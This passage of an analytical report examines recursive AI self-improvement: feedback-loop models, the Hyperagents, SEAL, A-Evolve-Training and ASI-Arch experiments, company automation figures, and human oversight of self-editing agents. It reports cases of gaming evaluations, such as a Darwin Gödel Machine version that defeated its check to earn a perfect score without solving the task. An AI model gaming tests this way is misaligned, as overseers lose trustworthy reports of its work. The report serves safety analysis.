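| 10 | 4.5 | 15.9 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 57.3 |
| 50 | 5.0 | 1,164 |

The total approaches a limit of $1/(1 - 0.8) = 5$ in the first loop and grows without limit in the second, but after three rounds the totals are close enough that a noisy benchmark could fail to distinguish them. Just below the threshold, a small change in the fraction of each gain that a loop returns also changes the limit greatly. A loop that returns 0.9 of each gain approaches 10, and one that returns 0.95 approaches 20.

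These totals include only the improvements that follow from a single gain. People also keep adding improvements, so progress can continue even when $r$ is below 1.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar number for a whole research organization, including its people and computers:

$$\mathcal{R} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

Here $a$ is how much a small gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, and $\chi$ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing and deployment to reach the next system. The term $\sigma$ is how much productivity falls as the easier ideas run out. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if $\mathcal{R}$ is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

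Suppose a gain could raise productivity by 20%, while the search for new ideas becomes 10% less productive. A company that passes on 40% of the benefit raises productivity by 8%, so its $\mathcal{R}$ is 8/10, or 0.8. If it improves its testing and passes on 55%, $\mathcal{R}$ rises to 1.1. The AI is equally capable in both cases, so compounding doesn't begin at any particular level of intelligence.

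### Fast progress without compounding, and the reverse

Rapid progress doesn't show that gains are compounding. In Burtsev's basic model, more money and computing power speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally, so $\mathcal{R}$ doesn't change. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. The combined growth is a factor of about 11 a year, and none of the three requires AI to do research.

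Slow progress doesn't rule out compounding either. In Burtsev's model, the effect of a gain can't grow faster than $\ln \mathcal{R}/\tau$ a year, where $\tau$ is the number of years an improvement takes to lead to better research. With $\mathcal{R}$ at 1.1 and $\tau$ at half a year, the effect needs at least 3.6 years to double. A 90-day waiting period between models would raise that minimum to about 5.4 years but leave $\mathcal{R}$ at 1.1. This matches the earlier calculation, in which a fixed wait delayed the acceleration without preventing it.

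Burtsev's simulations show that feedback can have large, lasting effects even if it stays above the threshold only briefly. In one simulation, AI takes 24 years to reach a level labelled AGI and 96 to reach superintelligence if it gives research no help. With feedback that never reaches the threshold, those times fall to about 21 and 74 years. With feedback that goes slightly above the threshold for a while and falls back before AGI, they fall to about 13 and 25. Burtsev chose most of the numbers behind these simulations for illustration, so the results aren't forecasts of actual dates.

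Improvements can also compound across organizations when they wouldn't within any one of them. If each gain at one of two companies leads to further gains 0.7 times as large at that company and 0.4 times as large at the other, it produces 1.1 times its size across the two. An experiment whose code and logs are published is part of a similar network, so its improvements may die out in the sandbox but keep growing outside it.

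Compounding can also stop because research gets harder. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually speeds up, then meets friction and levels off in an S-shaped curve. They consider it unknown at what point friction will begin to slow AI research. Before that point, growth that will later level off looks the same as the start of explosive growth.

### Are present loops strong enough?

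In September 2026, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues roughly estimated in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in human labor or computing power. It could if a 1% rise in the efficiency of algorithms raised the rate of further discovery by more than 1%. At exactly 1%, progress would continue at a steady exponential rate, and below that it would gradually slow.

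They split the loop into three steps whose strengths multiply together:

1. More research effort makes algorithms more efficient. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1% more effort eventually yields 1% more efficiency.
2. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
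3. More capable AI makes research more productive. There is almost no direct evidence about this step.

For the loop to sustain itself, each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about $1/6.5$, or 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI sped engineers up at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

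$$4^{1/16} \approx 1.09$$

or 9% a point. A 1% gain in research productivity would then come back as a further gain of about 0.6%. In the terms of the simple loop, $r$ is about 0.6, and the first gain grows to about two and a half times its size. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen about ninefold.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. Staff estimated their own productivity, and research also depends on computing power for experiments, which doesn't increase when engineers work faster. The survey was also about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview.

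However, an average can hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would still be 9% a point, but the last four points would each have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, citing OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing power spent on internal coding assistance grew 100-fold in six months.

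The first step is uncertain too. Under another estimate in the paper, algorithms become ten times as efficient each year instead of three. If research effort still triples, 1% more effort would then yield about 2.1% more efficiency ($\ln 10/\ln 3$), and the threshold would fall below 8% a point, so the same 9% would be enough. "Too weak to sustain itself" is therefore a reasonable reading of the central numbers, but this estimate reverses it.

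Chan and colleagues' central estimates of the returns to research effort, from 1.2 to 1.9, apply to a future in which AI does all the research. Today it does only part, so the estimates don't contradict this reading.

Cunningham and colleagues also leave out a slower loop, in which better AI earns money that buys more chips. Including it would make acceleration more likely. Bottlenecks, however, can limit acceleration. If two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI can improve only one, making that process ten times as cheap reduces the total cost from 100 to 55, and making it free would reduce the total only to 50. The paper calls the result a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can help with the other process.

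Progress could also compound in a narrow range of tasks, such as optimizing code that a computer can check, while AI's usefulness elsewhere grew slowly. A benchmark made up mostly of such tasks would make the acceleration look more general than it was.

### A program that rewrites its own improver

A company can't easily tell how much of its progress comes from better AI and how much from more staff and chips. In an experiment, researchers can isolate the effect of better AI by taking an improvement procedure out of one system and testing how well it works in another.

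Researchers first have to distinguish getting better at a task from getting better at self-improvement. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with reserving the term "recursive self-improvement" for growth in a system's capacity to improve. The two are hard to separate in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents were tested on programming and also modified themselves by programming, so a gain in one could also be a gain in the other. Learning to write better poetry, by contrast, would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

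*Hyperagents*, which Zhang and colleagues published in March 2026 and revised in November, addresses this by combining a task agent and an improvement procedure in one editable program, called a hyperagent. The task agent does the work, and the improvement procedure rewrites the program, including itself. At first, the task agent only passed each task to the underlying model and returned the answer. The improvement procedure received the code, the earlier test results, the number of iterations left, and an instruction to modify any part of the codebase.

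The system kept an archive of versions, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, and in the main experiments the underlying models, the tasks and the outer loop stayed fixed. Zhang and colleagues tested the system in four domains:

- **Programming.** Agents solved exercises from the Polyglot benchmark.
- **Paper review.** Agents read machine-learning papers and predicted whether conferences had accepted them.
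- **Robot reward design.** Agents wrote reward functions, the rules that score a robot's behavior during training, for a simulated four-legged robot.
- **Mathematics grading.** Agents graded proofs of Olympiad problems, and the researchers compared the grades with those of human experts.

Each method was run five times. In programming, the median score on the full benchmark rose from 0.084 to 0.267 (95% confidence interval 0.231 to 0.280). The Darwin Gödel Machine had gained about as much.

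In one set of runs, the system worked on paper review and robot design together for 100 iterations. The scores below are for held-out tasks, which were not used during the improvement.

| Method | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Improvement procedure never changes | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
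| No archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 exaggerates how much the agent's reviewing improved. The starting agent scored zero because it gave its answers in the wrong format, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an interface failure, not a lack of reviewing ability. During one run, a version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. If the held-out papers were similarly balanced, an agent could score about 0.5 by learning the format and accepting everything, so perhaps 0.2 of the gain reflects better judgment.

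The robot result is smaller but easier to interpret. The agents practised on making the robot walk forward, and in the final test they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. The obvious reward function rewards height directly, which teaches the robot to stand tall and scores 0.348. The evolved agents nearly always wrote functions that taught it to jump, which meant rewarding movements such as crouching that lower the body first.

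The version with an unchanging improvement procedure did so badly on paper review that most of its runs apparently never fixed the format. Changing the procedure therefore helped, but the starting procedure was crude. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose starting editor received detailed instructions, letting the agents become better editors accounted for less than half of the gain. An editable procedure probably helps more when the starting procedure is worse.

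The most demanding comparison is with a version of the Darwin Gödel Machine whose instructions people had adapted to each domain. The hyperagents had higher medians in both domains, but the differences weren't statistically significant. They roughly matched the adapted version without needing people to adapt them, which saves work but doesn't show that they surpassed their designers.

### Testing the improver somewhere else

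To measure the improvement procedure on its own, Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called imp@k:

$$\text{imp@}k = S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A_0)$$

An improvement procedure's imp@k is $S(A_{\text{best}}) - S(A_0)$, where $A_0$ is the starting task agent and $S$ is the score on held-out test tasks. The procedure gets $k$ attempts to produce a better task agent, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the one that does best on a separate set of validation tasks. The procedure stays frozen, so it can't improve during the test. If it turned an agent that scored 0.2 into one that scored 0.5 within 50 attempts, its imp@50 would be 0.3.

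The researchers took one hyperagent from each of five runs on paper review and robot design. They chose each one by how much its descendants had improved, rather than by its own score, and gave less credit to gains that came many edits later. They then moved these hyperagents to mathematics grading, which none of them had seen. The table gives the imp@50 over five runs. With so few runs, each 95% interval spans the lowest to the highest result.

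| What they transferred | Lowest run | Median | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hyperagent | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Improvement procedure only | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Task agent only | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Nothing | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.13 |

This is the paper's best evidence that the system became better at making improvements. The procedure worked almost as well alone as with its task agent, and it worked in all five runs. Only one run without it came close. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of 0.0 on the same test, so whatever they had learned didn't carry over.

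The wrong-format problem affects this test too, because the starting agents again scored zero on mathematics grading. According to notes that one evolved grader wrote into its own instructions, the two most common grades each apply to about 35% of solutions. If that holds for the test set, an agent that always gave one of those grades in the right format would score about 0.35. The transferred procedures did considerably better than that, but part of their advantage probably came from fixing a formatting mistake that the original procedure usually missed.

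### What the system built for itself

The procedures may have transferred so well because the system had, without being asked, built general tools for tracking its work. One tool recorded every version's score and compared the average of the latest five results with the average of the previous five. Another was a memory file where the system stored explanations and plans as well as scores.

In paper review, version 55 was right 63% of the time but rejected too many good papers. Version 64 was more balanced and nearly as accurate, at 61%. Version 66 accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy fell to 52%. The system wrote in its memory that an earlier edit had overcorrected, and planned to combine the strictness of version 55 with the balance of version 64. In the next edit, it added explicit criteria for rejection and told the agent to reject borderline papers.

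It also wrote a check that warned when nearly all of an agent's answers were the same. After one such warning, a more balanced version that was right 63% of the time replaced one that accepted 99% of papers. It also found that telling the model to be a rigorous reviewer was unreliable, and recorded the lesson "use structured processes, not attitude instructions". Later versions listed a paper's weaknesses, then applied fixed rules to reach a decision.

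The system learned to tailor its proposals to the number of iterations left. It suggested fundamental changes to itself when more than five remained, and critical fixes and cautious adjustments when two or fewer did.

The memory and tracking tools resemble records an experienced engineer would keep. They can still support compounding, because a procedure that records why an edit failed should waste fewer attempts later. But Zhang and colleagues infer the tools' importance from reading the code. They didn't remove the memory and the tracking separately to measure each one's contribution.

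### A head start or a compounding gain?

The transfer test shows that an evolved procedure was better than the original. For improvements to compound, the better procedure would also have to help produce a still better one, and the gains would have to hold up from round to round.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing this when they let the transferred hyperagents keep modifying themselves, including their improvement procedure, for 200 iterations of mathematics grading. The best agents scored 0.640 (0.550–0.720), compared with 0.610 (0.510–0.680) for hyperagents that started from scratch, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Experience from other domains sped up progress at first, but the hyperagents that started from scratch had nearly caught up by the end.

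Another comparison also suggests that gains did not compound strongly. A transferred hyperagent with a frozen improvement procedure reached 0.630 after 50 iterations. With 200 iterations and the ability to keep improving the procedure, the median reached only 0.640.

Zhang and colleagues reply that improvement gets harder near the top of a scale, so a small gain there may represent a lot of progress. This is a fair point, and it also applies to imp@k, which gives the same value for a rise from 0.7 to 0.8 as for one from 0.0 to 0.1. But scores above 0.640 were possible on this test. Starting from a grader designed by people, a transferred improvement procedure raised the score from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601.

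Five runs per method are also too few to rule out a modest advantage. With five pairs of runs, the study's statistical test can reach the usual 5% threshold only if the same method does better in every pair. The result is therefore weak evidence either way on whether improvements compound.

Even a clear advantage would be hard to interpret, because the experiment counts iterations rather than computing power. A later version could achieve more per iteration simply by calling the underlying model more often, which uses more computing power.

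Zhang and colleagues write in their paper's conclusion that gains compounded across runs. In the introduction, they write more cautiously that their results don't yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement. They also report that improvement levelled off within a few hundred iterations. The introduction's claim fits the evidence better.

### Opening the outer loop

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have levelled off because the system couldn't change its tasks or evaluation signal. Once an agent has learned what 100 practice tasks can teach, it has little to gain from further changes.

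Their preliminary test of an editable selection rule relaxed one of these limits. As described earlier, the rules that the agents wrote did no better than the one people had written. The standard method that they reinvented adds a bonus to each version's score:

$$\text{bonus} = w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N+1)}{n+1}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of children the version has, $N$ is the total number of children, and $w$ sets how much the bonus counts. A version with few children gets a larger bonus, so the program may choose it as a parent even if its score is mediocre. Some agents later added bonuses for variety and for recent versions, or raised $w$ when progress stalled.

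These ideas are sensible, but Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resulting rules were too complicated and too sensitive to their settings. The agents could find good components but did not reliably combine them into a better rule. There was no sign that control over selection led to faster improvement, though the test could have missed a moderate effect, since the median was 0.491 with an interval of 0.387 to 0.512.

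The researchers did not let the hyperagents change the rest of the outer loop, both for safety and to prevent them from gaming the evaluation, and to keep the runs comparable. In the main experiments they also fixed the selection rule, so they could attribute any gains to the hyperagents' changes to themselves. They acknowledge that these restrictions limit how far the system can improve, and suggest that later systems could also generate their own tasks.

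The restrictions that make the experiment safer may therefore also help keep its gains small. If gains level off in a closed loop, that is reassuring about repeating the same experiment, but it is much weaker evidence that they would level off in a system that can write itself harder tasks whenever it runs out of things to learn.

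## Do results on agent code carry over to systems that change their own models?

The hyperagents couldn't rewrite their tasks or retrain the models they ran on. A few research groups have gone further and let AI systems write training data, revise training recipes or design neural networks.

### What is different below the agent code

A reviewer can still read part of a deeper change. If a model writes its own training examples, the examples are text, and a training script is ordinary code. What nobody can read is the effect of the training. LoRA, a common way to update a model cheaply, leaves the original weights $W$ in place and adds the product of two thin matrices:

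$$W' = W + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ contains about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together contain 131,072 if they have a width of 16. Developers can store those 131,072 numbers separately and delete them later, so a LoRA update is easy to undo. But Yong and Bach's research showed that harmless-looking training data doesn't guarantee a harmless update. Undoing an update removes its useful changes along with its harmful ones, whereas a programmer can delete one faulty line from an agent's code and keep the rest.

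Testing also takes more compute when systems change their own models. Researchers can test a new prompt by running the agent again, but they have to train a model with a new training recipe before they can test it. With a small model, they can repeat the training to average out chance. With a large one, every repeat takes as much compute as the original run. Checking whether one trained model still refuses harmful requests only requires running it, while finding out whether a recipe reliably preserves refusals requires training several models.

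The third difference is whether refusals survive the changes. A frozen model keeps what it learned in training about when to refuse, although stored memories can make it less cautious in practice. Further training can remove that learning from the weights, and restoring the original prompt then won't bring it back. A network with a new design has to learn everything from the start, including when to refuse, so safety tests of the old network provide little evidence about the new one.

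### A model that writes its own lessons

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built SEAL, a system in which a language model helps to retrain itself. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, and short passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark. The model was meant to learn a passage well enough to answer questions about it later without seeing it.

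The model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. A fixed program trains a copy of the model on the passage and the list, then tests the copy with questions about the passage. The program does this with five lists for each of 50 passages, discards the copies, and trains the model on the lists that helped most. In the next round, the model should write better lists.

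| Training material | Accuracy after one passage | Accuracy after 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the model's own lists, before it learned to write better ones | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's lists | 47.0% | 43.8% |

After two rounds, a small model wrote slightly better lessons for itself than the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote for it. Further rounds brought diminishing returns. About half of the gain on single passages came from having lists at all, and the other half from learning to write better ones. With 200 passages, learning to write better lists added 2.8 points, or about 27 of the 974 questions, which is a weak result.

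In the second experiment, a model with about a billion weights solved visual puzzles from ARC, a test of abstract reasoning. For each puzzle it chose from a menu of training options, such as rotating the examples or changing the learning rate. After practice on 11 puzzles, it was tested with five attempts at each of eight others. Its choices led to a correct answer in 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5%), compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before practice. The model had learned to configure its own training reasonably well, but the sample was small, and Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. Settings designed by people solved all of them.

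SEAL does change itself, since the model that writes the training data is the one that learns from it. But *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a 2026 follow-up, points out that SEAL may only supply training data and settings to a fixed update rule, while a self-edit could in principle be any code, including code that improves the program around the model.

Besides accuracy, Zweiger and colleagues checked for forgetting. They updated the model on one passage after another and retested it on the earlier ones, where its accuracy gradually declined. The main text reports no test of refusals or other safe behaviour. The forgetting result makes such a test more important, because if updates on harmless passages can make the model forget facts it learned earlier, they might also make it less cautious.

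SEAL also needs a set of questions with known answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write these questions itself, which would let it learn from material that nobody has prepared. The model would then also be writing the test used to judge its own updates. Zweiger and colleagues hope that agents will eventually update their weights after each interaction. If they did, a safety test would cover only the version tested, which would be replaced after the next interaction.

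### Agents that train another model

In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale. Their agents revised the training of Nemotron 3 Nano, a 30-billion-weight model, for a public competition run by its maker, NVIDIA. Entrants trained the model to solve logic puzzles, such as solving equations or manipulating strings of bits.

In each of four rounds, eight identical agents started from the same workspace, which people had written and checked. One agent reran the standard training to show how much scores varied by chance. The other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as a new mix of training data. They edited the training recipe, launched the training, fixed failures and recorded the results. A separate agent summarized the round, and a meta agent rewrote the search policy, which contained the instructions for the next eight agents. The meta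 agent worked under a fixed set of rules that it could read but not edit.

The agents had two scores to go by. One came from an internal test, and the other from the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The agents' model scored 0.86 and ranked eighth of about 4,000, while the best entry by people scored 0.87. The 0.86 may slightly overstate how good the model is, because the system read the leaderboard after every round and used it to choose what to try next.

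In round 3, the agents raised the model's internal test score on equation puzzles, its weakest area, from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. In the next round, the meta agent stopped asking for higher internal scores and told the agents to look for changes that might lower the internal score but raise the leaderboard score. Shi and colleagues consider this their most important finding and take it as evidence that an autonomous system can revise what it counts as evidence.

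That seems too generous, because people had told the meta agent which score to rely on. The fixed rules made the leaderboard authoritative and treated a gap between the two scores as a signal to watch. The meta agent applied those rules well and identified which internal gains were misleading, but without the leaderboard, the system would have had no grounds for rejecting a record internal score of 0.93.

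The agents changed another model, not themselves. The trained Nemotron was never used as one of the research agents, and no round started from the previous round's weights. Winning recipes changed only the instructions for later rounds. This was deliberate, because an earlier version had specialized agents build on each other's unfinished work and failed because unnoticed variations accumulated. Starting afresh each round also keeps faults in one trained model from passing to the next, although a bad instruction in the search policy could still spread.

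Besides the scores, Shi and colleagues tracked random variation between runs and the gap between the internal and outside tests. They report no test of whether the model's behaviour had become less safe. They caution that the result comes from a single campaign with one model and one benchmark. They ran the same system on models of 120 and 550 billion weights but had no human results for comparison, so those runs show only that the process works at those sizes.

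### Automated network design

The boldest claim in this area came in a 2025 paper by Xu, Liu and colleagues about a system called ASI-Arch. The paper was called *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. AlphaGo is the program that beat a world champion at the board game Go, so the title suggested that AI had overtaken people at designing neural networks. The paper now has a plainer title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, but *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) still cites it by the earlier one.

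The system looked for better forms of linear attention. A standard transformer relates every token to every other one, and the computation this takes grows with the square of the text's length. With linear attention, the computation grows in proportion to the length, usually with some loss of ability. The language models o3 and GPT-4.1 proposed designs, wrote the code and analysed the results, drawing on notes from about 100 papers by human researchers.

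The search ran 1,773 experiments with tiny networks of 20 million weights, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet, an existing form of linear attention. Xu and colleagues tested about 150 of these at 340 million weights, and 105 achieved what the paper calls state-of-the-art results. They finally tested five at 1.3 billion weights. The best averaged 52.01% on 14 tests, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison.

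The paper's abstract emphasizes that the improvement of 0.97 points is nearly three times Mamba2's 0.34. Only the best of the five designs improved that much. The five averaged about 0.56 points above DeltaNet, and one scored below Mamba2. On the six tests not used in the search, the average gain was only 0.29 points. The results table gives one score per design and no margin of error, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

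The new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. That is a serious drawback for designs whose main attraction is efficiency. The main comparison doesn't include a standard transformer.

Xu and colleagues report that the number of successful designs grew almost linearly during the search, and conclude that more computing power reliably produces more discoveries. But a search that never got better at searching would also show linear growth. If a fixed share of attempts beat a fixed baseline, twice as many attempts yield twice as many successes, so the trend does not show whether gains compound. The count is also easier to raise than it sounds, since three quarters of the early designs beat the baseline. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) gives the same figures of 1,773 and 105, but describes the 105 more modestly, as designs that surpassed DeltaNet.

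Even so, design rules that the system drew from its best networks improved three other kinds of network at 340 million weights, by 2.05, 0.35 and 0.14 points. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (October 2026) reported a design, found after only 63 candidates, that beat newer baselines and kept its advantage at about 1.3 billion weights. The design gives the network two kinds of memory and lets the second learn only what the first got wrong. The searches used different methods and baselines, but automated design has clearly become useful for small networks.

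ASI-Arch did not change itself, because none of the designs it found went into o3 or GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues checked for more than performance, mostly to catch cheating. A network can get a very low error by looking ahead at the words it is supposed to predict, so the program discarded any design whose error fell more than 10% below DeltaNet's. This cutoff is similar to the Infinity Machine's rule about unusually large gains. Later tests confirmed that changing a later word didn't affect earlier predictions.

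Another part of the selection is less reassuring. The program scored each design with

$$\text{Fitness} = \tfrac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

where the two $\Delta$ terms are improvements over DeltaNet, $\sigma$ flattens large improvements, and $J$ is a language model's opinion of the design, from 0 to 1, including its novelty and elegance. As the designs improved, the flattening left less to separate them on measured results, so the judge's opinion counted for more. Xu and colleagues wanted this, to encourage variety. In a system that designed its own successor, it would mean that a model's taste increasingly decided what the next model was like.

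The networks had only learned to predict web text and had no trained refusals, so the experiment can't show how a change of design affects such refusals.

### The five-level scale

In September 2026, a large group of Chinese researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and elsewhere proposed a five-level scale for such systems in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve without human intervention* summarizes it. At level 1, a system carries out improvement procedures that people designed. At level 2, it chooses how to improve itself. At levels 3 and 4, it works out what new information or experience it needs and adapts to changes after its release. At level 5, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to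 successor systems.

The experiments fit the scale roughly as follows, with Hyperagents added for comparison.

| System | What it changed | Whose model or code | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Weights, through training data and settings | Its own | 1 to 2 |
| A-Evolve-Training | Training recipe, data and search policy | Another model's, plus its own search policy | 2, with a limited form of 5 |
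| ASI-Arch | Network design | Separate small networks' | 2 at most |
| Hyperagents | Agent code, including the improvement procedure | Its own | A limited form of 5 |

ASI-Arch and most of A-Evolve-Training arguably don't belong on the scale, because their improvements were never applied to the system that made them. Hyperagents comes closest to the top, but it doesn't change its underlying model. The scale measures how much a system decides for itself, not how deeply it changes itself. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), for instance, places its own system at the first three levels, although that system improves robot skills around a frozen model. A regulator who used only the scale would rank a program that rewrites prompts above one that retrains its own weights.

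A system's level of autonomy also doesn't show how good the evidence is, and *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) treats the two separately. A-Evolve-Training, for example, reached its level in one campaign, which nobody has repeated.

Outside experts disagree about what such experiments show. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, calls the idea that AI will start building better and better AI by itself "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. The hardware requirement seems too strong, because algorithms have improved greatly apart from any gains in hardware. Testing is a more serious obstacle, as the misleading internal score showed. Kayla Blomquist of the University of Oxford, interviewed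 for the same article, expects people to hand over responsibility gradually, so there may never be an obvious last model built by humans.

### What companies report

The most consequential work of this kind happens inside companies, and the public knows about it mainly through the companies' own figures. For example, Claude writes a large share of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the preview release of its coding tool, Claude Code. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that code output per person had grown to eight times its earlier level by 2026. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, and Der Spiegel (2026) reports that developers still have to check the model's code line by line.

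A newer measure is meant to cover research as a whole. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledges, so an error in how Claude judges research would affect the figure.

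OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

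According to CNA, the Chinese company Z.ai also wants to build a "fully self-training system", and plans to spend about 60% of the net proceeds from a $5 billion fundraising round on that and its next models.

An independent study had less encouraging results for research that starts from an open question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 work on two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol turned out much the same.

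Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already answered a question may judge a different answer harshly. Anthropic has also released stronger models since. But the result fits the other experiments well. SEAL had an answer key, A-Evolve-Training had a leaderboard, and ASI-Arch had a baseline to beat, so in each case people had already decided what would count as success. Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in their survey, where self-improvement was strongest when a program could check the signal and weakest when a model had to assess itself. They add that better checking doesn't solve the separate problem of choosing what is worth evaluating.

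The company figures don't conflict with the rejections, since a model can lead a quarter of a company's research tasks without being able to choose a good question. They also don't show that a company has closed the self-improvement loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* notes that a change to one component may not make a system better at research in general. Still, this work is closer to recursive self-improvement than the published experiments in one important way, because Claude helps write the code that trains the next Claude, which then helps with the research.

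### Safe because distant, uninformative because distant

Researchers who experiment on agent code can reasonably say that their work is safe because it is so different from work on systems that change their own models. Their agents can't alter a model's weights, and if the sandbox is sound, the worst likely outcome is a bad program, which can be deleted.

But the same distance limits what a good safety record can prove. An experiment that couldn't have damaged a model's refusals gives no evidence that retraining would leave them intact. None of the three deeper experiments reports a before-and-after test of refusals in its main results, so they don't supply that evidence either. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that performance gains alone don't show that a system has stayed safe, and these papers measured little else.

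Bad results carry over better than good ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small experiment has a 95% chance of a clean result if deeper self-modification is safe and a 90% chance if it is dangerous. Someone who began at even odds should become about 51% confident that it is safe after a clean result, but 67% confident that it is dangerous after a fault, because faults are twice as likely in the dangerous case.

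The lesson about not relying on a single score applies to both agent code and model weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's hallucination experiment, version 114 earned a perfect score without solving the problem. In A-Evolve-Training, a 30-billion-weight model's internal score rose by nine points, but its leaderboard score rose by one. The cause there was probably different, since nobody reports any tampering with the test. Reading the edits to find the cause carries over less well. Zhang and colleagues could see from the edits how version 114 had defeated the check, whereas Shi and colleagues had to infer from further training runs why the internal gains didn't transfer.

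Moving from agent code to model training is also easy. Coding agents did the research in A-Evolve-Training, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produces better coding agents. Someone could take agent code that evolved on harmless programming exercises and give it a training script to edit. The safety argument based on a frozen model would then no longer apply, even though the agent code was unchanged.

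## Can people follow and review the changes?

Pointing a harmless agent at a training script starts a different experiment, which other people will notice only if they are following what the system changes. They might read and approve each edit before it takes effect, which can keep out bad edits. They might watch the agent while it works and stop it if something goes wrong. Or they might examine the logs afterwards, when they can find the cause of a fault but it is too late to prevent it.

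"Human oversight" can mean any of these. Zhang and colleagues list it as a precaution for the Darwin Gödel Machine, where it meant that people monitored the run but did not approve each edit.

### Watching an agent edit itself

*A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) describes a system built to be easy to watch. It works much like the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that the best version so far always makes the next edit. Benchmark score makes up half of a version's rating, and low cost and speed make up a quarter each. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with frozen weights.

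Over 15 iterations, which cost about $7,000 in total, the agent's success rate on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified rose from 17% to a peak of 53%. Near the end, the rate fell from 44% to 27% in one iteration, then reached its peak in the next. Much of the early gain came from faster file editing, which mattered because the agent had only five minutes for each task. In a separate run on mathematics and science questions, the agent barely improved.

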